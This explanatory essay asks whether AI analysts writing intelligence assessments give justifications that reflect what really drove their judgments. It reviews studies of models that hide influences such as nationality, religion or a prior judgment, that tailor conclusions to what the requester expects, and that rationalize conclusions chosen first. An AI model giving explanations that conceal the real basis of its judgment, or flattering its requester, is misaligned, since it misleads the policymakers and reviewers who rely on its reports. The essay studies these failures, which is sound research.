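McMahon argues that an AI tool should be able to explain why an alternative was less persuasive, and whether the weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis. That is a reasonable demand on the argument, but a model that had settled on devaluation before it began writing could easily meet it by finding weaknesses in the hypothesis it had rejected. Researchers have used probes to predict small models' answers before the models wrote any reasoning, though on much simpler questions than this one.

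Intelligence services have a procedure, known as ACH, that is meant to keep analysts considering alternative hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then takes one item of evidence at a time and scores how well it fits each hypothesis. In a common version, the scores run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative scores count toward the total, and the hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.

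For the devaluation, an invented matrix might look like this.

| Evidence | Devaluation | Controls on moving money | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserves have fallen for six months | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A central banker remarked that the bank would soon let the currency fall | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| The finance minister promised to hold the exchange rate | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the negative scores | −1 | −2 | −3 |

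Devaluation is the most likely outcome in the matrix. The analyst then removes evidence that doesn't help separate the hypotheses, checks how sensitive the result is to a few critical items, and lists indicators to watch. Here, deleting the central banker's remark changes the totals to −1, 0 and −1, so controls become the most likely outcome. The matrix clearly shows that the judgment depends on the remark.

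Heuer recommended the method for controversial issues partly because it leaves an audit trail of what the analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. But the matrix shows how an analyst reached a judgment only if the judgment came from the matrix. An AI analyst could choose devaluation first and then fill in scores that favor it. In this example, scoring the minister's promise at −2 instead of −1 would tie devaluation with controls, and a reviewer could hardly call either score wrong.

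ACH has other weaknesses as a guide to what is true. Mandel and colleagues point out that it ignores supporting evidence when it scores hypotheses. A hypothesis that fits four items very well but conflicts strongly with one scores −2 and ranks below one that fits almost nothing but conflicts only mildly with one item. The method also gives no guidance on base rates, meaning how common each outcome is before any evidence comes in.

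#### Trials with human analysts

The 50 British analysts were taking part in a trial of ACH. Half were trained in the method for half a day and told to use it, and the other half worked however they liked. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined their written work. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, was within each tribe. The researchers calculated that the captive's most likely tribe was the Conda, with a 46 percent chance.

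| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the most likely tribe correctly | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The last row gives the most direct evidence on whether a matrix shows the basis of a judgment. Nine of the 25 trained analysts filled in a matrix and then reached a conclusion that did not match it, so anyone who used those matrices as a record of the analysts' reasoning would have been misled. Only 5 of the 25 followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides.

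The comparison with the untrained group is less reliable because the researchers could assess consistency for only 16 untrained analysts, all of whom had chosen to use their own scoring rules. Some trained analysts may also have had good reasons to depart from a matrix that ignored useful information.

ACH training did improve analysts' ability to recognize useful evidence. Mandel and colleagues asked both groups to rate how useful each trait was for identifying the tribe, then compared the ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 for the trained analysts and 0.17 for the others. Among the untrained analysts, those who rated the evidence better also gave more accurate final probabilities, but among the trained analysts they were hardly any more accurate. That difference is uncertain, with only 25 people in each group, but it suggests that analysts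 can learn to identify the important evidence without basing their judgment on it. An assessment by such an analyst would cite the right sources even though its conclusion did not come from them.

The analysts had an average of only 14 months' experience. The task used fictional tribes and supplied every relevant probability, which Dhami and colleagues argue should have made ACH easier to apply than in a real case. Participants in a legal study, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), also seemed not to apply the method properly.

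#### Tests with language models

Models can easily produce the format. In an early demonstration, Lawfare, an online publication on national security, gave ChatGPT Heuer's eight steps to analyze whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in its war with Ukraine. Lawfare found that clear prompts could generate the procedure, but the output was superficial without careful prompting.

In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) tested models, including GPT-4, on material much closer to what an analyst works with. They used three sets of fictional field reports of the kind used to train intelligence analysts, with a hidden plot to uncover and irrelevant reports mixed in. With ordinary prompts, the models mostly summarized the reports.

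The researchers then added a memory that grouped related reports under each developing hypothesis. On one set of 41 reports, this system scored 0.81 at separating relevant from irrelevant reports (1 is perfect), compared with 0.65 for a simple clustering method. The models still could not write convincing arguments from what they had found. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do much better. The memory is still interesting because it records which reports the system filed under each hypothesis, though not whether those reports affected the final narrative.

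A more recent test covered many more cases but none from intelligence. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the conclusions from 988 cases drawn from sources such as accident investigations, company filings and scientific papers. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses to investigate, once directly and once with a menu of 12 techniques adapted from an intelligence manual, including ACH. Another model compared the results in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings like those used in chess.

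The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60. The best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. Stronger models did not benefit consistently more or less than weaker ones. One observed failure was "candidate compression," apparently a narrowing of the list of hypotheses, which ACH is meant to broaden.

The models could choose among 12 techniques, so these results do not isolate the effect of ACH. The results also concern the quality of the proposed hypotheses, including their variety, and a model could propose five varied hypotheses even if there was no chance it would adopt four of them.

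An article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can now test alternative hypotheses at scale, work that used to take analysts a great deal of time. Models can quickly fill in matrices comparing hypotheses against evidence, but if the same model fills in a hundred of them with the same bias toward one conclusion, the alternatives are no more likely to be chosen than they were in the first.

The system's design may help more than the number of matrices. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that diagnose software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. Several specialist agents contribute hypotheses to a ranked list, so one agent can suggest a cause that another overlooks. An engineer can then check the list in order. The evaluation covered only 12 cases and tested whether the system found the right fault, not whether its explanations were faithful.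 An agency that borrowed the design would also have to make sure the model drafting the assessment followed the ranking, since nine of the British analysts did not follow their own matrices.

Rejected alternatives are the hardest of the three parts to check, because the claim concerns a judgment that the model did not make. An agency could add evidence for controls on moving money and run the task again. If the judgment switched to controls, the model could have reached that alternative given different evidence. If it stayed with devaluation, the model might have rejected controls whatever the evidence, or the new evidence might have been too weak to justify a switch. To tell which, the agency would need to know how much evidence ought to change the judgment, and good analysts could disagree about that too on a question like this one.

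## What unstated influences could shape a model's judgment about a foreign state?

An agency can check whether a factor moved a judgment only if someone thinks to test that factor. The hint experiments are a poor guide to what might sway an assessment of a foreign government, because their hints involved things like professors and stolen answer keys. Directive 203 is a better guide because it specifies which influences analysts should resist or declare. Four influences could easily reach an AI analyst through its prompt, and ODNI does not treat them all the same way.

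| Influence | What Directive 203 requires |
| --- | --- |
| Nationality of a source or of the state being judged | Describe a source's possible bias and motives (Standard 1), and state any assumption the argument depends on (Standard 3) |
| Order and wording of the reports | No specific rule, but analysts must use techniques that reveal and reduce bias |
| An earlier published judgment | Be alert to its influence, and say whether the new judgment matches it (Standard 7) |
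| What the requester seems to expect | Forbidden: no audience, agenda or policy viewpoint may shape the assessment |

Researchers have found that all four influences can change a model's output, though not always in tests on political material. Far fewer studies have checked whether the influence appears in the model's explanation.

### The nationality of a source

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether a model's opinion of a text depends on who supposedly wrote it. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, such as no named author, "a person" or "a person from China," for a total of 192,000 ratings.

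When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90 percent. Attributing the same statements to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models. The effect was largest on international relations, where agreement fell by 24 percent for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, and by 14 percent for Grok 2. The drops for o3-mini and Mistral were under 5 percent, and Mistral's could have been due to chance. The effect also varied by topic, as DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 23 percent on the war in Ukraine but rose by about 1 percent on the war in Gaza.

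The models explained their ratings, and some of the explanations that Germani and Spitale quote mention the influence. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty a score of 85 out of 100 when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from a person from China. It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to follow the One-China principle. A reader could see that this is a bad reason, because a claim isn't less true when its source would be expected to disagree with it. Intelligence analysts may even give extra weight to a source who speaks against their own side's position.

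These are selected examples, however. Germani and Spitale did not count how many of the explanations mentioned nationality, so the study doesn't provide a disclosure rate.

### The nationality of the state being judged

A country's name can also change the reasons a model gives. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios in which one country's forces commit a possible crime against another, then swapped the two countries and kept every other fact the same. Seven open-weight models classified the crime, rated its severity, and argued for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared 5,600 pairs of responses and scored each pair from 0 to 15 for how unevenly the model had treated the two countries.

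Two long responses always differ somewhat, so the researchers used fictional countries and peaceful pairs, such as France and Germany, as controls. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension more unevenly than the controls, by amounts ranging from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B.

In one scenario, an army abducts children and forces them to fight. When the army was Azerbaijan's and the children Armenian, Mistral-Small-3.2 raised the possibility of genocide. When the researchers swapped the countries, it did not mention genocide. Both responses cited articles of international law, and someone who read only one could not have known that the country's name had affected which crimes the model discussed.

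Other differences were visible in the text. In 22.3 percent of the pairs in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, for example by objecting that the events were factually wrong. A reader can at least dispute an objection like that. Abboud and colleagues did not measure how often the models acknowledged that the country had influenced them. They also turned the models' reasoning off or set it to low.

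The study also gives stronger evidence that models treat countries unevenly than it does about which countries they favor. For instance, most pairs involving Iran and Israel favored Israel, but this lean shrank when the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge, so some of it may have come from the judge.

Models also give different countries different advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about matters such as border disputes and alliances, varying the countries to produce 66,473 questions. When asked to choose between using force and not using it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The results were largely the same when the researchers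 used only scenarios that all five countries shared.

These models are now old, but DeepSeek V3, which the researchers added for the 2026 version of the benchmark, also showed country-specific biases. The benchmark scored only the option each model chose, so it provides no evidence on whether the models' explanations would have mentioned the country's influence.

A country's identity is often a good reason for a different judgment. Russia and Britain have different histories, armies and alliances, and an analyst who ignored those differences would do poor work. But an AI analyst might judge that a country is likely to devalue its currency mainly because it has learned to regard governments in that region as unreliable. If its assessment cites only the country's foreign reserves, readers cannot see that assumption and so cannot dispute it.

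### The order and wording of reports

The order of the documents in a prompt can affect what a model writes. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that when models summarized several news articles together, the summary was closer in meaning to the article they saw first. If a search tool lists the central banker's remark above the finance minister's denial, the model could give the remark more weight. An analyst would never cite a report's position among the documents as a reason to believe it, so a model that has learned to write like an analyst is unlikely to either. In the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the answer options.

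Wording can affect a model's response even when the meaning stays the same. As a further control, Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening sentence of each prompt, without swapping the countries. On a scale from 0 to 3, the two responses differed by an average of 0.94 in the depth and balance of their arguments. Swapping countries in conflict or tension produced a difference of 1.18, which is not much larger. Much of what looks like reasoning about a particular country may therefore be variation that any small change to the prompt would cause.

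This variation need not change the conclusion, but Jensen and colleagues cite a wargame study in which prompts with similar meanings led models to recommend inconsistent courses of action.

Loaded wording in a model's sources could influence its judgment because such wording carries an opinion. Reports on the same military action may call it a "security operation" or an "invasion," depending on who wrote them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes a test called POLI-SHIFT, which compares the effects of contested terms, politically loaded premises and information about the user. An AI analyst whose sources are mostly one side's officials could adopt their terms along with their facts. The citations would be correct, but the assessment would not mention that the officials' wording had influenced the judgment.

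### Earlier judgments

Standard 7 requires comparing the new judgment with the old one. The simplest way to do this with an AI analyst is to include the last assessment in the prompt, but that also exposes the model to the influence of the earlier judgment, which the directive warns analysts about.

The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from finance. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models read company filings and forecast earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). Without seeing analysts' forecasts, the models gave a figure within the analysts' range 41.1 percent of the time. When the prompt included the analysts' consensus, this rose to 59.5 percent. The forecasts also became less accurate measured against reported earnings, and they beat the best individual analyst about 7 percentage points less often.

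Moving toward a consensus is often sensible because the consensus may contain information that the filing lacks. In this case, doing so made the forecasts look more professional but increased their errors. An agency that judged an AI analyst by how closely its drafts matched the service's established view would have thought the analyst had improved.

A similar problem could affect models that check drafts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that leaving a score from an earlier round in a grading model's prompt makes the new grade less independent. If an agency used a model to score drafts against the tradecraft standards and left the first score in the prompt, the second score might partly repeat the first.

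Neither experiment used political material, and the reported results cover the models' forecasts and scores, not whether the models acknowledged the influence in their explanations. The closest evidence on disclosure comes from *Lie to Me*, which used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether models disclosed the hints they were given. Models disclosed the hint least often when it was a supposed earlier answer.

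Standard 7 does not solve this problem. The claim that a judgment is consistent with last quarter's may be true, but a policymaker may take it to mean that the service examined the question twice and reached the same answer. If the AI analyst wrote "probably" because the last assessment used that word, the service examined the question only once. The Iraq estimate had a similar flaw because it layered new judgments on old ones.

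### Finding influences that models don't mention

In all these studies, the researchers chose the influence in advance, so they could have missed others. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for influences and also checked whether the models mentioned each one. It tested seven models on decisions about whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students.

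1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. It doesn't see any of the decisions.
2. For each factor, a model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasizes the factor and one that removes or reverses it. Another model rejects factors whose versions differ in other important ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions. If the factor has no influence, the decisions that change should go in each direction about equally often, so a clear imbalance is evidence of influence.
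4. Another model reads the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. The researchers drop the factor if more than 30 percent of these cases cite it as a reason.

The researchers call a factor that passes every stage an unverbalized bias. They use "bias" for any systematic effect on the decision, whether or not it is unfair. They measure each bias by the difference in acceptance rates between the two versions. The effects were small, usually between 2 and 6 percentage points.

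| Decision | Model | Unmentioned factor | Effect on acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | +3.7 points |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 points |
| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Ability in Spanish | +4.0 points |
| University admission | QwQ-32B | Female applicant | +6.0 points |

Earlier researchers had found gender and race effects by hand, but the effects of tone and language were new findings. The effect of formal tone could matter for intelligence files, which may contain both a polished diplomatic cable and a rough translation of an intercepted call.

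The loan decisions also show how a model can hide an influence without misstating the facts. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing a debt-to-income ratio that was too high, and approved the other on the stated grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion, which was cited in only 12.4 percent of the decisions it changed.

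To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method found 85 percent of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. About a third of the biases it found in the ordinary models are less certain, because their confidence intervals included zero. The method also can't find a factor that no person or model proposes.

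The amount of data this method needs is a bigger obstacle for an intelligence service. The researchers tested each factor on between 766 and 2,500 applications, because an effect of 4 points can't be detected in a handful of cases. No service has a thousand comparable files on whether a government will devalue its currency. A service could pool files on many countries and questions, but the average might then hide an influence that mattered for only one country.

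### What the requester expects

Models respond strongly to signs of what the person asking wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree most. They changed only a sentence about the person asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

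| Description of the person asking | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' than Republicans', range over six models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative description lowered the share by between 28 and 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Describing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI hardly changed it. Saying that the asker worked for a think tank, either the progressive Center for American Progress or the conservative Heritage Foundation, produced a weaker version of the same pattern. This suggests an AI analyst might respond to the name of the office that sent a request.

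Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time when the prompt did not describe the person, 87 percent when it described a progressive, and 19 percent when it described a conservative. A model can infer an audience from the question itself, so removing the requester's name from a prompt may not be enough to keep the audience from influencing its answer.

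It is unclear whether the models were pleasing the asker or following what they took to be an instruction to answer as a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that instruction-following cannot be the whole explanation, partly because the models inferred an expected answer even without a description. This shows that the models can infer an expectation, but not that the expectation changed their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues also report that telling a model to impersonate a Republican shifted its answers more than telling it to impersonate a Democrat, so the lopsided pattern is not unique to sycophancy. Either explanation is a problem for an agency, because a policymaker who mentions a view in a request isn't asking the agency to adopt it.

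Other cues have weaker or less consistent effects. When Abboud and colleagues told models that the user was a law student from one of the two countries in a scenario, the responses often changed, but in both directions. For Qwen3.5-397B, 21 percent of the pairs moved toward the user's country and 9 percent moved away from it. This was the largest net effect among the seven models and the only statistically significant one. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested stated opinions and identity labels separately on 13 models and found that some responded more to opinions and others more to identity labels. An agency therefore can't assume that a model unaffected by a requester's job title would also be unaffected by the requester's opinion.

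There is much less evidence on whether models' explanations disclose this influence. In Törnberg and Schimmel's main test, the models answered with a single letter, so there were no explanations to examine. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) examined explanations on ten political topics, but it asked users how closely the explanations matched their own views, not whether the model acknowledged tailoring them to the user.

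Mehta reports that on general questions, models followed cues about pleasing the user 45.5 percent of the time and acknowledged them 43.6 percent of the time. As with Mehta's overall figure, it is unclear whether the second number is a disclosure rate. The most relevant result is still from Gema and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to say they intended to tailor their answers when the user's preferences came from documents that a tool had retrieved.

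The requester's expectation is the most serious of the four influences because an assessment has no legitimate place to disclose it. An AI analyst can discuss a source's nationality under Standard 1 and an earlier judgment under Standard 7, but if it wrote that it chose "likely" because the requester seemed to favor that answer, the agency would reject the draft. A model that has learned what acceptable assessments look like would give reasons about the country instead.

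Suppose a treasury official who wants to offer a foreign government an emergency loan asks whether devaluation is now likely, "as we expect." The AI analyst writes that six months of falling reserves outweigh the finance minister's promise to hold the exchange rate. An official who opposes the loan asks the same question, and the AI analyst writes that the minister's promise makes the chance roughly even despite the falling reserves. Both drafts cite the same reports accurately and use neutral language. Claude Sonnet 4 varied its treatment of the ratio of debt to income in much the same way. The officials would have to compare the two drafts to see the problem, but each receives only one.

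Each official is also unlikely to question the draft, because it agrees with what that official already thought. Someone who expected devaluation and then reads that the intelligence service judges it likely will probably become more certain, even though the service has only repeated the official's own opinion and added citations. Human analysts are under the same pressure, as the CIA's retractions in February 2026 suggest.

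## Do human analysts know their own reasons any better?

People also give reasons that did not produce their conclusions. A human analyst who absorbed an opinion from a former boss can sincerely attribute it to the reserve figures, so it may seem unfair to expect more of a machine. The strength of this objection depends on how well people can report what influenced them, which psychologists have disputed for half a century.

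### Stockings and word pairs

Much of the dispute goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The language models that Turpin and colleagues tested also never mentioned the order of the answer options.

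Another of their studies closely resembles a hint experiment. Eighty-one students memorized word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon," and later answered questions, such as one asking them to name a detergent. Memorizing the relevant pair raised the average frequency of the target answer, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. When asked why they had given an answer, students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could remember them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

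When the researchers then asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson compared these reports with the size of the effect:

awareness ratio = N(students who reported an influence) ÷ N(students who were influenced)

They could not tell which students the pairs had influenced, so they estimated that number from how much more often students who had seen the pair gave the target word. Across the eight target words, the number of students who reported an influence ranged from 0 to 244 percent of that estimate. Unlike a disclosure rate, this ratio can exceed 100 percent. At 244 percent, more than twice as many students reported an influence as had probably experienced one. Mehta's models may have overreported influence in the same way when asked a leading question.

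Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behavior by judging what would plausibly have caused it, not by remembering the process. Their best evidence is that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. If they are right, people explain themselves accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. An analyst would probably name the central banker's remark as an influence but not the order in which the cables arrived.

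People also reported influences that had no effect. Students read a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib did not detectably change the passage's emotional impact, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Similarly, an analyst could sincerely name a linchpin assumption that the judgment never depended on.

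The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret the stocking study, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics who cite it are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

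### What people can report

In the main reply, *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can reliably report whatever they are paying attention to, as long as it is still in short-term memory. People who think aloud while solving a problem are mostly reporting such information. If someone asks them about it later, or asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer.

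According to Ericsson and Simon, many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed invited this kind of inference because researchers often asked their questions too late, and some questions couldn't be answered from memory, such as how a person would have behaved under different conditions. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people who said where they were about to put a card put it there in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. A later study, *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), also found that reports made during a decision generally revealed more about it than reports made afterward.

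The stockings result still holds despite this reply. The interviewers asked for reasons as soon as the shoppers gave their choices, so delay can't explain the answers. The shoppers had probably never thought about position, so by Ericsson and Simon's own account they could not have reported it. Ericsson and Simon also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone's thinking is fairly reliable about what it contains, but not about what it omits. Zaman and Srivastava defend chains of thought in much the same way.

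An assessment is a poor format for analysts to report their own reasoning. They may write it days after they first formed a view, and to summarize which sources mattered most, they have to generalize about a long process instead of recalling particular moments. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that such reports will rely heavily on inference.

### Explaining a choice they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test people's explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly handed them the other one instead.

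Participants noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent even when the researchers included suspicions reported later. Independent raters found that participants explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, while others described the face they had originally chosen.

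The same group repeated the experiment in a shop with jam and tea (Hall et al., 2010, *Magic at the Marketplace*). Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions, and notes that in earlier experiments many people missed the change even after researchers accounted for attention and engagement.

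Mirtaheri and Belkin ran a similar test on language models by inserting answers the models had not chosen. Both experiments show that a person or model can fluently explain a choice they did not make, but not that explanations of real choices are usually false. An analyst who had spent a month on the devaluation file would presumably notice if an editor reversed the judgment, but might not notice if the editor added a reason, and might even defend it.

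### Evidence that people know more than this

More recent work suggests that people know their own reasons better than earlier studies indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

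The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of movies. When 147 decision scientists predicted the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

To test Nisbett and Wilson's claim about outsiders, Morris and colleagues also showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for movies. People therefore seem to know something about their decisions that others cannot infer from seeing their choices.

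This result may not apply far beyond the study. The researchers told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, though leaving those people out lowered the correlations only slightly. More importantly, every attribute was on the screen and was a respectable reason for choosing a home, so the study did not test whether people could report an influence like the position of the stockings.

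Models may have some of this self-knowledge too. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Interpretability* that language models can describe complex internal processes that drive their decisions. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predict its behavior better than other models' explanations do, which supports the same conclusion as the comparison with human observers.

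These results don't show whether people or models disclose more. The shoppers' disclosure rate was zero, well below the rates for reasoning models. But most of the models' hints were explicit sentences, while nothing drew the shoppers' attention to position. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions with the same hints.

### What Heuer found about experts

Intelligence services have known about this problem for decades. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. One chapter, *Do You Really Need More Information?*, concludes that experts usually misunderstand how they weigh evidence. They overestimate the importance of minor factors and underestimate how much a few major ones determine their judgments.

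Heuer's evidence came from experts in other fields. In one experiment, stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities from figures such as earnings growth and dividend yield. They then explained how much weight they had given each figure, in enough detail for someone else to apply the same rules. Researchers can infer the actual weights by finding the formula that best reproduces an analyst's predictions. In its simplest form:

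prediction ≈ w₁ × earnings growth + w₂ × dividend yield + …

A large w₁ means the predictions moved a lot with earnings growth, whatever the analyst said about it. Heuer counted at least eight studies of this type, including one on the future growth of poor countries. He wrote that the formula always described the experts' decisions better than the experts did.

This evidence is weaker than Heuer's summary suggests. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman told readers of *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* to treat the stock market experiment as an illustration of a method, not a finished investigation, because its participants and cases were limited. The comparison also favors the formula, since researchers fit it to the same decisions it has to describe.

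A simple weighted sum can also misrepresent an expert who reasons differently. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968), Slovic studied two stockbrokers who rated stocks on 11 factors and found that both often let the importance of one factor depend on the others. Morris and colleagues criticize research from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone adds up weighted factors, since only 40 percent of their own participants did. That criticism may also apply to some of Heuer's studies.

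In another experiment in the chapter, eight experienced horse-race handicappers ranked the horses in 40 past races, first using the 5 items of information each handicapper considered most useful, then 10, 20 and 40. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but their confidence rose with each increase. Similarly, an analyst may cite 40 reports for a judgment that rests on five, and may sincerely believe that the other 35 made it more solid.

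Heuer also thought analysts typically form a picture first and then select the pieces that fit it. The British analysts whose conclusions did not match their own matrices are some evidence for this.

### Questioning people and rerunning models

If analysts often misjudge their own reasons, an agency needs other ways to find out what a judgment is based on. It can question a human analyst over weeks or months and compare the answers. Ericsson and Simon's work suggests asking about events the analyst can remember, such as which cable came first or who first suggested a devaluation, rather than why they reached the judgment. Even a cooperative analyst, however, cannot report an influence they did not notice. An AI analyst can answer questions about past events reliably only if the agency has kept records of what the AI searched for and wrote.

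Human analysts also have careers to protect. An analyst who knowingly credits the wrong source risks being caught and losing the trust of colleagues. This discourages lying but doesn't prevent sincere mistakes, and career concerns can also discourage analysts from admitting that the real influence was the boss's opinion. Heuer noted that analysts receive little systematic feedback, and that even when an event they predicted happens, they seldom know whether it happened for the reasons they gave. A good reputation for forecasting is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model has no career, so any such pressure has to fall on the people who build it and approve its drafts.

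Groups of analysts can record disagreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau included its dissent from the judgment about Iraq's nuclear program in the 2002 Iraq estimate, so readers could see that competent people had read the evidence differently. A dissent makes a one-sided argument easier to spot, though it doesn't reveal why the majority believed what it did.

Models have one large advantage because an agency can run the same task again with one input changed. A person cannot unread the central banker's remark, but researchers can give the file to two groups, one with the remark and one without. As Johansson and colleagues point out about the classic studies, however, a difference between groups doesn't show which individuals misreported their reasons. With a model, both sets of runs come from the same system. A thousand runs with the remark and a thousand without would measure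 its average effect to within about 4 percentage points.

The disadvantage is that copies of a model have the same weights and so share its errors. Human analysts can share errors too, as they did over Iraq, but twenty analysts covering twenty countries have different teachers, habits and former bosses, so some of their mistakes will cancel out. If one model writes all twenty assessments and slightly overrates the chance of devaluation in a particular region, it will look to a policymaker as if several governments are heading for trouble at once. The assessments will seem to corroborate one another, and a second copy of the model may well agree with them if asked to check.

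The objection that people rationalize is therefore correct, and any argument for banning AI analysts fails if it assumes that human justifications are faithful. The objection does not justify a lower standard for AI, because readers need to know what a judgment is based on, whoever wrote it. The human evidence shows that a written justification was never sufficient proof of how an analyst reached a judgment. Agencies have partly made up for this by questioning analysts and letting colleagues dissent. If they replace the analyst with a model and only read its justification, they lose much of that protection and also fail to use the one test that works better on models than on people.

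## Would present rules and reviews notice a false justification?

People other than the policymaker might also catch a false justification. Colleagues and editors read a draft before an American agency publishes it. Directive 203 also requires agencies to evaluate their finished products against its standards. It provides for an analytic ombuds, an official who hears analysts' concerns about bias, political pressure and poor tradecraft.

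Suppose an AI analyst based its "probably" on the central banker's remark but cited the falling reserves as the reason. An evaluator would look for a description of the sources, an explanation of the uncertainty and a stated linchpin assumption. The draft contains all three, so it would score well.

| Tradecraft standard | What an evaluator can find in the text | What the evaluator still doesn't know |
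| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, sources | The draft names its main source and describes its quality | Whether that source moved the judgment |
| 2, uncertainty | The draft gives a cause for the uncertainty | Whether removing that cause would raise the confidence level |
| 3, assumptions | The draft states a linchpin assumption | Whether the judgment depends on it |
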